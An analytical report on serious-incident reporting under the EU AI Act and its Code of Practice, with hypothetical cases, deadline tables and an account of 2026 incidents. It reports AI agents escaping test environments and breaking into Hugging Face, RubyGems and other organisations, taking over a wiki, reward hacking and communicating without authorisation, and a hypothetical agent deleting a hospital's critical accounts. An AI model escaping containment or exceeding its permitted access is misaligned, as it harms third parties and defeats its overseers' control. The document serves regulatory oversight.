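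Pistillo also argues that the Act can apply to a model that never leaves the company. A company puts an AI system into service when it supplies the system for its own use, and a capable model has to be built into such a system to be of much use in-house. Under recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market once its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. The Act would then cover the model from the day staff start using it for real work, and Article 2(8) would exempt only the research and testing before that day. Otherwise, Pistillo adds, the Act would apply to in-house systems with weak, specialised models but not to those with the most capable ones.

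This is a reasonable argument, but it depends heavily on a recital, which can help interpret a rule but cannot override it. The Act defines placing on the market as first supplying a model in the EU "in the course of a commercial activity". Putting a system into service for one's own use also has to happen in the EU, so an agent used only by staff in California may be outside the Act altogether. Pistillo calls the question open.

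Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face reportable but warn that future incidents may not be. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, notes that, according to OpenAI's technical report, an internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the intrusion. Andrš argues that companies cannot assume a model is outside the EU AI Act just because it stays in-house.

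The Code, by contrast, covers a model's whole life, including development. This is compatible with the exclusions if the model eventually goes on the market. Article 55 then binds the provider, and an incident during development is evidence about risks the provider has to assess. It is less certain whether the provider should also have reported the incident when it happened, because the Act may not have applied to the model yet.

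If the developer never releases the model, the Code cannot by itself create a legal duty to report. A signatory that reports an incident with such a model is keeping a voluntary promise. Unless the Commission adopted an argument like Pistillo's, it would find it hard to fine a company for not reporting. The problem is smaller if a released model was also involved in the event, because the provider may then have to file a report for that model's role alone.

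### Five hypothetical events

In these examples, the model is on the EU market and poses systemic risk, which leaves only the first three questions.

| Event | Listed harm | Does the Act require a report? |
|---|---|---|
| A man dies after a chatbot tells him that his chest pain is harmless | Death | Yes, if prompt treatment might have saved him |
| Thieves copy a model's weights, with no known misuse | None so far | Probably not, but the Code has a category for it |
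| An agent disables a hospital network for three days | Probably serious harm to patients' health | Yes, if any patient suffered such harm or essential records are lost for good |
| Agents fill an abandoned website with text | None | No |
| A recruiter uses the model to screen applicants, and it rejects women | Infringement of equal-treatment law | Yes if the bias is widespread, doubtful for one small recruiter |

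The death is the clearest case. It resembles the Commission's example of a system that classifies a patient as low risk, causing a doctor to miss a condition that would otherwise have been easy to identify. A warning not to use the chatbot for medical advice would not help the provider much, because people will foreseeably do so anyway. If the heart attack would have killed the man even in hospital, the chatbot's answer did not cause his death, but the provider does not have to settle that before reporting. If the chatbot had told him to call an ambulance and he had stayed at home, there would be no incident.

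The theft of the weights probably does not meet the Act's definition of a serious incident. The provider still has a working copy, so the theft fails the draft's main test for property damage, and nobody has suffered any other listed harm. It is also doubtful whether a theft by outsiders is an incident "of an AI system" at all. However, act legal's list of deadlines includes one for serious cybersecurity breaches and gives the theft of model weights as an example. A signatory to the Code should therefore report the theft, even if the Act does not require it. If the thieves later use the model in an attack that kills someone, the theft becomes an indirect cause of a death, and the case for reporting it under the Act is much stronger.

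In the hospital case, suppose an IT contractor asks an agent to delete unused accounts, and the agent deletes the accounts the whole network depends on. Staff restore everything from backups after three days. A hospital network is very likely critical infrastructure, and the disruption is serious because it puts patients in danger, but it is not irreversible. It would be irreversible if the backups failed and patient records were permanently lost. Even with good backups, three days without a network will probably keep some patients in hospital longer or delay urgent treatment, and under the draft guidance a prolonged hospital stay can be serious harm to health. The provider would have to ask the hospital about its patients, because the provider's own logs record only what happened to the computers.

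The abandoned website is the opposite case. The agents behaved unexpectedly, so there was an incident, but nobody was using the site and its owner could delete the text. Hennis reached a similar conclusion about the dormant German wiki, though OpenAI filed a report anyway. The answer could differ if the agents had published many people's private information or overloaded a server that an essential service needed. If the agents could easily have done either, a signatory might have to treat the event as a near miss and reconsider its risk assessment.

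The recruiter's case depends on where the bias came from and how many people it affected. The Commission uses biased recruitment tools as an example of both indirect causation and a reportable infringement of fundamental rights. If the recruiter told the model to prefer men, the discrimination was mainly the recruiter's doing, although the provider should ask why the model complied. If the model marked women down without being told to, it is probably doing the same for other recruiters, and the infringement could easily reach the large scale that the Commission requires. One recruiter with forty applicants would probably not reach that scale. In either case, the provider may not find out, because rejected applicants seldom know that a model ranked them, and a single recruiter may not see enough applications to notice a pattern.

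## Filing the report: deadlines, contents and follow-up

Once a provider decides that an event is probably a serious incident, it has to report it. Commitment 9 of the Code, set out in full in *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), turns this duty into a procedure with six steps:

1. Look for incidents, and tell customers, users and other outsiders how to report one to the provider or directly to the AI Office.
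2. Document each incident under nine headings.
3. Send an initial report covering the first seven headings within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.
4. Send an updated report at least every four weeks until the incident is over.
5. Send a final report covering all nine headings within 60 days after resolving the incident.
6. Keep the records for at least five years from the incident or from the date of the record, whichever is later.

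Under the Code, a provider has resolved an incident when it has adopted corrective measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. Blocking the responsible account would not be enough, because the provider must also consider whether the same thing could happen elsewhere. The Code sets no limit on how long an incident can stay unresolved, so the provider largely controls when the 60 days begin. Until the incident is resolved, the provider must update the AI Office every four weeks.

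### Deadlines by type of harm

| What the model led to, or probably led to | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to physical or mental health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

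The Code sets these deadlines in days but uses business days for other documents, so weekends presumably count. A provider may miss a deadline only in "exceptional circumstances", which the Code does not define.

Providers have more time to report a death than a power failure. A likely reason is that authorities can still limit the damage from a spreading disruption or a stolen model if they hear about it quickly.

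Cybersecurity breaches are not on the Act's list of harms. Because the Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority, a signatory could argue that the five-day deadline applies only to breaches that also cause a listed harm. Relying on that reading would be risky, because signatories would then hardly ever have to report a theft of weights, which the Code expressly mentions. Some events have no deadline. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that the Code sets none for an event like the takeover of the German wiki.

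The Act requires providers to report "without undue delay", which can be stricter than the Code, whose deadlines are outer limits. Suppose a provider has all the facts about a death on the third day but holds the report until the tenth while it prepares a press statement. It meets the Code's deadline, but it would find the week's delay hard to justify under the Act.

### When the clock starts

Each deadline runs from the day the provider becomes aware that its model was involved in the incident. Involvement is easier to establish than causation. If the logs show that an agent was changing settings on a hospital's network when the network failed, the model was involved, whatever the cause turns out to be.

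A provider must file a report if it reasonably suspects that the model caused a harm in the table, but it may not form that suspicion until days after learning of the model's involvement, or may learn of the harm itself much later. Under a literal reading of the Code, the deadline could then expire before there was anything to report. It makes more sense to count the deadline from when the provider both knows of the model's involvement and has reason to suspect that it led to such a harm.

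Even on that reading, the date can be hard to determine because the Code does not define awareness or specify whose knowledge counts. Suppose a customer complains on Monday, an engineer notices strange log entries on Thursday, and a colleague reproduces the fault two weeks later. If the support desk's knowledge counts, the reporting period may start on Monday, but if only the incident team's knowledge counts, a company could delay its deadline by passing complaints on slowly.

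The European Commission's draft template for high-risk systems, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act* (2025), has separate fields for the dates when the company detected the incident and when it realised it had to report it. The Code's nine headings include neither date. A provider can protect itself by recording each warning sign, who saw it and when, and why they did or did not pass it on.

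Outsiders often find the problem first. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, the public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, companies that agents had broken into, and the AI companies themselves. An outsider may name a model before its provider has checked anything, and may name the wrong one. An accusation probably creates a reasonable suspicion if it comes with logs, but probably not if it comes without evidence. Providers also have to follow media reports, so claiming not to have noticed a widely reported incident would amount to admitting poor monitoring.

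In *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026), the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE proposed that deadlines for EU incident reports, including those under the AI Act, should run only from when a company confirms an incident. It argued that the current mix of deadlines makes companies file premature updates when they should be fixing the problem. That is a reasonable concern for a small security team in the middle of an attack. But the company decides when an incident is confirmed, so a slow investigation would delay the report.

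Under the Code, a provider must file on time even if it lacks some of the facts, and must record what it does not know. The Code does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, although providers might understandably want to wait until they are certain because filing can feel like one.

### An example from first suspicion to final report

Suppose the hospital incident from the previous section happens in March 2027. While clearing out unused accounts for an IT contractor, an agent deletes the accounts the network depends on, but this time the backups are incomplete. The provider of the agent's model has signed the Code. In the deadlines below, day one is the day after the starting date.

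| Date in 2027 | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 1 March | The agent deletes the accounts, and the network is down until Thursday | None, because the provider does not know yet |
| Friday 5 March | The contractor complains to the provider's support desk and blames the model | If the clock starts here: 7 March for infrastructure, 20 March for harm to health |
| Tuesday 9 March | Logs confirm what the agent did; the hospital reports that two patients needed longer stays and that some records may be lost for good | If the clock starts here: 11 March for infrastructure, 24 March for harm to health |
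| Thursday 11 March | The provider files its initial report | First update due by 8 April |
| Monday 22 March | The hospital links a patient's death to a delayed operation | 19 March if counted from 9 March, 1 April if counted from 22 March |
| Tuesday 23 March | The provider sends an extra update about the death | The 8 April update is still due |
| Thursday 8 April | The provider sends the regular update, which now explains the cause | Next update due by 6 May |
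| Tuesday 20 April | New safeguards are in place, the provider has reassessed the risk, and the hospital has rebuilt what records it can | Final report due by 19 June; no further updates needed |
| Friday 18 June | The provider files its final report | Keep the report until at least 18 June 2032 |

On 9 March, nobody knew whether the records were permanently lost, which would make the disruption irreversible. The provider had good reason to suspect they were, and was right to work to the shortest deadline that might apply. If it had treated the event only as harm to patients' health, it would have had until 24 March.

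The AI Office could still argue that the reporting period began with the complaint on 5 March, which would make the initial report four days late. The provider could reply that the complaint included no evidence and that its engineers checked the logs within two working days. The provider could have avoided this dispute by filing a very short report over the weekend.

The literal reading of the deadlines cannot be right, because ten days counted from 9 March ended on 19 March, before the hospital had linked the death to the network failure. The Code does not specify whether a provider must file a new initial report when an incident it has already reported causes a new harm. An immediate update should satisfy the AI Office either way.

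The Code allows a provider to cover similar incidents within the reporting period in one report, as long as it meets the deadlines for the first incident. If the same agent had wrecked a second hospital's network on 10 March, the provider could have reported both incidents together.

### Filling in the template

The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* states that the template's fields follow Commitment 9 and that providers can use it to show that they comply with Article 55. According to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025), the Commission said it aimed to make reports consistent and transparent.

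The law firm act legal would have expected a clear field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. A provider should state this at the top of the report anyway, along with the date it became aware of its model's involvement.

The answers below are for the hospital incident, as they might stand in the final report.

| Field | Weak answer | Good answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Start and end dates | Early March | 1 March, 09:40, to 4 March, 16:00; some records permanently lost |
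| 2. Harm and victims | Disruption at a customer's site | A hospital without its network for three days, two patients kept in longer, and one death that doctors link to a delayed operation |
| 3. Chain of events | An agent made an error | The agent treated every account without a recent human login as unused, including those that ran the network |
| 4. Model involved | The product's name | The exact version, with its tools, permissions and active safeguards |
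| 5. Material showing the model's involvement | Logs are available | The agent's commands and reasoning, the contractor's instructions and the hospital's server logs, with a note of who holds each and what is missing |
| 6. Response | We are strengthening our safeguards | Since 10 March, the agent has needed a person's approval to delete more than five accounts |
| 7. Recommendations to authorities | None | Warn other hospitals that let agents manage accounts |
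| 8. Root cause | Unexpected model behaviour | The approval step covered files but not accounts, and the provider had never tested it on accounts |
| 9. Related patterns | None known | 31 earlier sessions in which an agent tried to delete such accounts and a person stopped it |

A provider may redact only what other EU law requires it to, such as patients' names. The level of detail should depend on the severity of the incident.

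Reports are most likely to describe effects without causes in the eighth field. "Unexpected model behaviour" only repeats that something went wrong. The Code requires the provider to describe the outputs that led to the incident, the inputs behind them, and any safeguard that failed or that someone bypassed. In the hospital case, the outputs are the deletion commands, and the contractor's vague instruction is one of the inputs. Neither explains why the agent could carry out those commands without asking anyone, which is the part the provider can fix.

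A good root cause analysis also lets the provider predict when the fault will recur. The provider's engineers could replay the contractor's task on a copy of the network, with and without the approval step, and report how often the agent deletes the wrong accounts. If they cannot explain why the model chose an action, the report should list the explanations they tested and ruled out.

The initial report does not have to give the root cause. If the provider in the example had understood the fault only at the end, the AI Office could have waited until 19 June for an explanation, 110 days after the network failed. However, the provider may not hold back what it already knows, because each update must add new information as it becomes available. The provider also runs its own investigation. GovAI notes that the EU rules do not require an independent one, so the AI Office has to rely on the provider's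 account unless it uses its own powers to check.

The sixth field covers corrective measures, and the Commission has been more explicit about it than about any other field. When Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed in September 2026 that OpenAI had reported the wiki incident, he described incident reports as "not just a tick-box" and, according to Hennis, added that a provider has to be precise about the measures it intends to take.

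For the hospital incident, a precise answer would state which versions now have the new approval step, when the provider added it, and how often agents still got past it in tests. If part of the fix is unfinished, the answer should include a completion date and the person responsible. The fix also has to match the cause. Better instructions for contractors would do little to fix an approval step that never covered accounts. Helping the hospital rebuild its records would repair some of the harm but would not prevent another incident.

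### Other reports on the same event

A report to the AI Office does not replace reports that other EU laws require. Often a different company has to file them.

| Law | What triggers a report | Who files it | First deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2, on cybersecurity | A significant incident at an essential or important service | The service, such as a hospital | Early warning within 24 hours |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Loss, theft or exposure of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | The organisation responsible for the data | 72 hours |
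| Cyber Resilience Act, on product security | A flaw that attackers are actively exploiting, or a severe security incident, in a digital product | The manufacturer | Early warning within 24 hours |
| AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident with a high-risk AI system | The system's provider | 2 to 15 days |

In the hospital example, the hospital would probably have to file the first two reports, because its network failed and it lost patient records. If an attacker had stolen users' conversations from the model provider's servers, the provider would probably have to file a GDPR report. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026) describes a compromise text that would extend the GDPR deadline to 96 hours and require reports only for breaches likely to pose a high risk to people.

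The reporting duties in the Cyber Resilience Act have applied since 11 September 2026 (Business Quarter, *EU cyber reporting rules enter force*, 2026). Manufacturers file through a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A desktop or phone app for using a model probably counts as a digital product under the Act. If attackers exploited a flaw in such an app to take over users' agents, the provider might have 24 hours to submit an early warning through ENISA's platform and five days to send its first report to the AI Office.

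The range for high-risk systems comes from the law firm Jones Walker (2025). Companies probably do not have to file reports on these systems before December 2027. Latham & Watkins advises companies that fall under both Article 55 and Article 73 to align their reporting processes where possible. Banks and other financial firms already report major IT incidents under a separate law, DORA. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* explains that AI systems in financial services therefore need an additional AI Act report only for incidents that involve fundamental rights. This exemption does not cover providers of the underlying models.

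The EU has been trying to reduce this duplication. In its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several digital laws, the Commission proposed a single entry point where a company could file one notification under several of them. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus and incident reporting* lists the laws covered, which include NIS2, the GDPR, DORA and the Cyber Resilience Act, but not the AI Act. *Regulatory Simplification*, by the telecoms company Telefónica, also notes that the proposal did not yet include AI incident reporting. DIGITALEUROPE has asked lawmakers to add it.

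They do not seem to be moving in that direction. A May 2026 compromise text, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), would not amend the AI Act. In October, the member states agreed to replace the single EU entry point with one in each country, plus an information point at EU level, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). The European Parliament had not yet settled its own position. Even the Commission's original version would have started no earlier than 18 months after adoption, according to Slaughter and May's *EU proposes single entry point for cyber incident reporting*.

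Model providers will therefore have to keep filing separately with the AI Office for the foreseeable future. The Council's version would also make it harder to add their reports later, because a national entry point would just have to forward them to the AI Office, an EU body.

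## The 2026 incidents and the AI Office's response

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI notified the AI Office. Several similar cases became public over the next two months, some disclosed by the developers themselves and others exposed by outsiders. The AI Office has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, and by early December it was reportedly preparing formal proceedings against both.

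| What happened | Who revealed it | Formal report to the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July | OpenAI confirmed its models' role in July | Yes |
| OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki | The press, with OpenAI confirming it later | Disputed, probably not |
| OpenAI's agents targeted the software registry RubyGems in May | Independent security researchers, on 11 September | No, as of 18 September |
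| An Anthropic model got into three organisations' systems | Anthropic, during the summer | Unclear |
| A Google model got into three companies' systems | Google, on 18 September | Unclear |

### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI may have missed an early warning. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, cites security experts who found that OpenAI's team had noticed unusual communications during tests in May. The team let training continue, which, according to the commentary, embedded the behaviour in the model's weights.

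The intrusion began in July with an internal test of the models' cyber abilities. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI had designed the test environments to keep its models off the internet. The models got out anyway and compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. The agents ran on two models, one already on the market and the other the internal research model, which had the broadest confirmed role.

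The intrusion became public in two steps, on 16 and 21 July. OpenAI confirmed that its models were responsible and reported the incident to the AI Office. OpenAI has signed the Code, so its reporting can be judged against the Code's deadlines. Even if the company learned of its models' role only on 21 July, it had to file an initial report on a serious cybersecurity breach by 26 July. If it had classed the event only as serious harm to property, it would have had until 5 August.

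On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report, and METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, published its own investigation. According to Huxiu, OpenAI described four kinds of misaligned behaviour in models running with reduced safeguards, including reward hacking (getting a good score without doing the task as intended), excessive fixation on a goal and unauthorised communication.

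### The German wiki

OpenAI's agents also took over DseWiki, a dormant German-language wiki, and used it as a discussion forum. OpenAI had not disclosed this when the press reported it, but confirmed it afterwards.

The sources conflict on whether OpenAI filed a report. On 7 September, the Belgian news agency Belga and The Brussels Times reported that the Commission had confirmed an OpenAI incident report when asked about the wiki. A day later, Hennis also took the report to be about the wiki. But on 18 September, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* stated that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident. As evidence, it linked to Euractiv's coverage of the Commission's "not just a tick-box" warning, which was part of the same exchange with the press.

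The Commission was most likely confirming the Hugging Face report. It had certainly received that one, and a spokesperson who mentions "an incident report" when asked about the wiki can easily give the wrong impression. Euractiv's article is also later than the others and covers OpenAI's incidents one by one. OpenAI may still have sent the AI Office something about the wiki that Euractiv did not count as a formal report.

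OpenAI probably did not have to report the takeover, because it caused none of the listed harms. *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (Hennis, 2026) criticised OpenAI for having no standard of its own for reporting misbehaviour. The company announced one on 16 September.

### RubyGems

RubyGems is an online registry from which programmers download software. On 11 September, independent security researchers published evidence that OpenAI's agents had targeted it in May and tried to exploit a newly discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information. It could not confirm that they had tried to exploit anything.

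A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the case and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not filed a formal report. Euractiv concluded that OpenAI might be interpreting "serious incident" fairly narrowly, since the only case it had reported, the one involving Hugging Face, was also its most serious known case.

That reading is defensible. If OpenAI's version is correct, nothing harmful happened at RubyGems. If the researchers are right but the attempt failed, it was a near miss, which the Act does not require anyone to report. A successful attack would be different because programmers worldwide build products on software from such registries.

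The narrow reading still has a drawback, since the public learned about the events at RubyGems four months late and from outsiders. The AI Office should have had another way to learn about them. If the same tendencies lay behind the events at RubyGems, the wiki and Hugging Face, OpenAI's final report on Hugging Face should cover all three as related patterns. Outsiders cannot check whether it does because the reports are confidential.

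### Anthropic, Google and Meta

Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model reached the internet during a cybersecurity test and gained "unauthorised access" to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) describes the model as recent.

Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents about the incident, but it is unclear whether these included a serious incident report. A company that shares documents voluntarily can choose what to include and when to send them, which the Code's reporting procedure does not allow.

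Google disclosed its incident on 18 September. According to Soares, a Gemini model had got into the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, which it had treated as part of the exercise. Huxiu adds that Meta's Muse Spark model also broke into outside systems during an evaluation. Meta has not signed the Code, so its only deadline would be the Act's requirement to report "without undue delay".

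### Whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face intrusion

Bastians and Herbosch say that this intrusion was reportable and that similar ones may not be. Whether they are right depends mainly on what harm the agents caused and whether the Act covers the models the agents ran on.

It is unclear which of the four listed harms applies. Serious harm to property is the natural candidate, but the Commission's draft guidance leaves open whether that includes harm to data. If the agents accessed many people's personal data, the intrusion might also count as an infringement of fundamental rights. The Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches fits better, but the Code is not law.

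Whether the Act covers the incident depends heavily on the released model's involvement. If the research model had acted alone, Hugging Face would have suffered the same damage, but OpenAI could have relied on the Act's exemption for research and testing before release. A report to the AI Office would then have been voluntary, unless the Commission had adopted the broader reading that Pistillo and Andrš propose for models used in-house.

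The exemption does not help OpenAI with the released model, because testing a product that customers already use is not pre-release testing. The company would still have other arguments.

The provider could claim that the research model would have broken in without the released model's help, in which case the released model would not have caused the harm under the Commission's but-for test. This would be hard to establish, because the test depends on whether the harm would have occurred in the same form. A provider also has to file as soon as it reasonably suspects that its model was a cause, long before anyone could repeat the attack with one model removed.

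OpenAI could also argue that the version in the test ran with reduced safeguards and was never available to customers. This argument is weaker because the Code expects evaluators to test the version with the fewest safeguards. If a provider uses that version as evidence about its product, it can hardly call it a different model when the test goes wrong.

The Act therefore probably did require a report, but only because a released model took part. If Article 55 covers only the released model's role, a provider that has not signed the Code might describe only that role and leave out the research model, although the research model did more. A signatory could not do this because the Code requires it to describe the whole chain of events.

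The important question in the Anthropic and Google cases is whether the models were already on the EU market at the time of the tests. On 11 September, the Commission declined to comment on which model versions were available in the EU, according to the German news site heise, cited in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

### The lawyers who doubt that the Act applies

Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that some lawyers go further and argue that these tests fall entirely outside the Act because of its research exemption. Huxiu's commentary argues from the Act's definitions that a developer has none of the duties for general-purpose models until it releases the model. It criticizes lawmakers for regulating a finished, static product when much of the danger arises during training and testing.

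Parts of the Act fit poorly with this view. Article 55 also covers risks from developing these models, and a company may have to notify the Commission about a model it is still training. Lawmakers would have had little reason to write either rule if they had wanted to ignore everything before release.

A sceptic could reply that both rules concern models intended for the market, and that a company can assess the risks of development when it prepares the release. The sceptic probably has the stronger argument for a model that its developer never intends to release.

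The Commission may try to avoid the dispute over reporting. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission would then have to show that the company should have expected its agents to leave the test environment and had done too little to stop them, but not that any event met the definition of a serious incident.

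The May communications would be important evidence for that argument, since they suggest OpenAI had reason to look more closely two months before the intrusion. The Commission would still have to persuade a court that the Act's risk assessment duties applied during the test. It could do so more easily for OpenAI's released model than for the research model.

The dates also make fines harder to impose. EU law does not generally allow penalties that did not exist when the conduct took place, and the events at RubyGems and Hugging Face happened before the Act's fines took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission would have a stronger case over failures that continued after that date, such as a required report that was still missing in September or a risk assessment that the company had not updated.

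### The AI Office's powers

Articles 91 to 93 and 101 of the AI Act set out what the Commission can do, usually through the AI Office:

1. Request information (Article 91). The Commission can demand the documents that a provider has to keep and anything else it needs to check compliance. It must explain the purpose and set a deadline.
2. Evaluate the model (Article 92). If the information is insufficient, or if there is a systemic risk to investigate, the AI Office can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.
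3. Require measures (Article 93). These include steps to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has given rise to serious and substantiated concern about it.
4. Restrict, withdraw or recall the model (also Article 93).
5. Impose a fine (Article 101) of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Before the Commission requires measures, the AI Office can open a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers adequate commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

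The Commission also does not have to use its other powers before fining a provider. It can fine one that intentionally or negligently breaches its duties, refuses access for an evaluation, ignores a required measure, or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

The Commission's power to request information may be its most useful one in the disputed cases. OpenAI and Anthropic both have models on the EU market, so the Commission can question them as providers without first proving that a particular incident was reportable. A company that leaves out an important incident covered by the request risks a fine for the incomplete answer, even if it never had to report the incident.

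The AI Office began with requests titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* explains that if a company does not answer, the Commission can send a further request, and the company risks a fine if it still does not reply.

Withdrawal and recall are the most severe powers, but they are poorly suited to these incidents because the Commission cannot withdraw a research model that its developer never put on the market. The failure was in the test environment, so stronger isolation and closer monitoring during tests would do more to prevent another escape.

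A provider with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion in the previous financial year could be fined up to 3 percent of that, which is €600 million, or about eleven days of sales. For a smaller developer with a turnover of €100 million, 3 percent would be only €3 million, so the €15 million limit applies instead, which is 15 percent of its turnover. The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. The fine can be much lower than the maximum, because the Commission has to consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, and the amount must be proportionate.

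### The first requests in August

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, and Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed them to Euractiv later that week. She did not name the recipients, but said they included some developers of the most advanced models. Others did not get a request because the Commission had been in close dialogue with them for months.

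The safety questions covered how companies secure their models and physical infrastructure to prevent people or AI from stealing a model. The Commission also asked how much access companies give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. Huxiu's commentary describes this as one large round of requests about systemic risk and names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the recipients. But Virkkunen, whose own account is better evidence, said the safety questions were separate and went to a smaller group.

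At least one of these questions concerned the cause of the incidents, though none was about a particular incident. According to Constantin, Virkkunen told the Act's scientific panel on 9 October that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

### The public warnings in September

On 11 September, a journalist asked Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier about the incidents with OpenAI's agents. Regnier replied that it was high time for the companies to "get their house in order" and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models. Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not publicly mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents before.

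A recall was very unlikely at that point. The AI Office had only just begun to collect information, and it has not announced an evaluation of either company's models. Regnier's statement was probably meant to encourage cooperation. He also said the Commission was in close contact with both OpenAI and Anthropic.

*Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the incidents were also on the agenda when the AI Board, which brings together representatives of the member states, met on 17 September. A spokesperson told Euractiv that the Commission was meanwhile talking to OpenAI and other leading developers about planned changes to their alignment and control techniques.

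### The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

On 9 October, the news agency dpa-AFX reported in *KI-Angriffe* (2026) that the Commission had sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins. Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the Commission as investigating both companies and questioned whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. According to Constantin's summary of the Euronews report, the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient.

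It is not entirely clear whether this was a new round. In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, Virkkunen described requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring, which were the topics of the August round, and she did not name any company. But Stanciuc's account suggests a separate set of requests. It dates the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic to October and describes narrower questions, in which the Commission asked for more detail on the break-ins and whether they had affected any organisations based in the EU.

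An attack on an American company can qualify as a serious incident, because the definition does not require the harm to occur in the EU. The duty to assess and mitigate risk, however, concerns systemic risks at EU level. The Commission could argue that an attack on a platform with many European users shows such a risk, but this would be easier to argue if the agents had also broken into a European organisation.

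The Commission asked both companies further questions in November. Uuk reports that it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response.

If companies had reported every relevant event, the AI Office could have counted the incidents itself. That it had to ask for the number supports the view that the duty to report serious incidents captures only part of what regulators want to know. The question about safety practices could also help the Commission with the problem of dates, because it covers what the companies did after the incidents, including since the Commission gained the power to impose fines.

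In November, Virkkunen warned that incidents like the Hugging Face intrusion often cross borders and are likely to recur. She said the EU was raising the matter in the G7, the G20 and the United Nations.

### Possible formal proceedings

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Stanciuc's account of that report, proceedings could open in December, but the decision might be delayed until January.

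The Commission was more cautious in public. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies from both companies. More than four months after the Hugging Face intrusion became public, the Commission had, by its own account, used only the first of its powers with either company.

If the Commission opened proceedings, it would still have to gather evidence and give the company a chance to reply before it could find a breach or impose a fine. The company could challenge the final decision in the EU's courts, which could then rule on whether the Act covers a model that escapes during a test.

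## How liability law treats the same events

Even if the Commission fined OpenAI, Hugging Face would have to settle or sue to recover what the intrusion cost it. Its chances would depend on which country's law applied and what kind of loss it suffered. Under EU product liability law, a manufacturer has to pay for some of the harm a defective product causes even if it was careful, but only if the victim is an individual. A company whose servers are attacked generally has to rely on national law and prove that the developer was at fault. Two lawsuits over the intrusion are under way in California, one filed by a non-profit and the other by the state's attorney general.

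### Software under the new Product Liability Directive

The EU has had common rules on defective products since 1985, but lawyers long disagreed about whether they covered software. The EU's *Liability for defective products* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, settles this by treating software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or the developer's servers. It also treats the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer.

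If a company builds another company's model into its product and the model makes the product defective, the model's supplier can be liable as the manufacturer of a component. The victim can then claim the full amount from either company. If the manufacturer is based outside the EU, its importer or authorised representative in the EU can be liable too, which helps people harmed by American developers' models.

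The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A business that builds such software into a commercial product is still liable for its defects.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to bring their laws into line with the new rules, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The rules apply to products placed on the market after 8 December. The original text read "after 9 December", and the European Parliament's official summary, *Liability for defective products*, repeats that date. Because the 1985 rules continue only for products released before 9 December, neither set of rules would have covered products released on 9 December itself. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) closed this gap in May.

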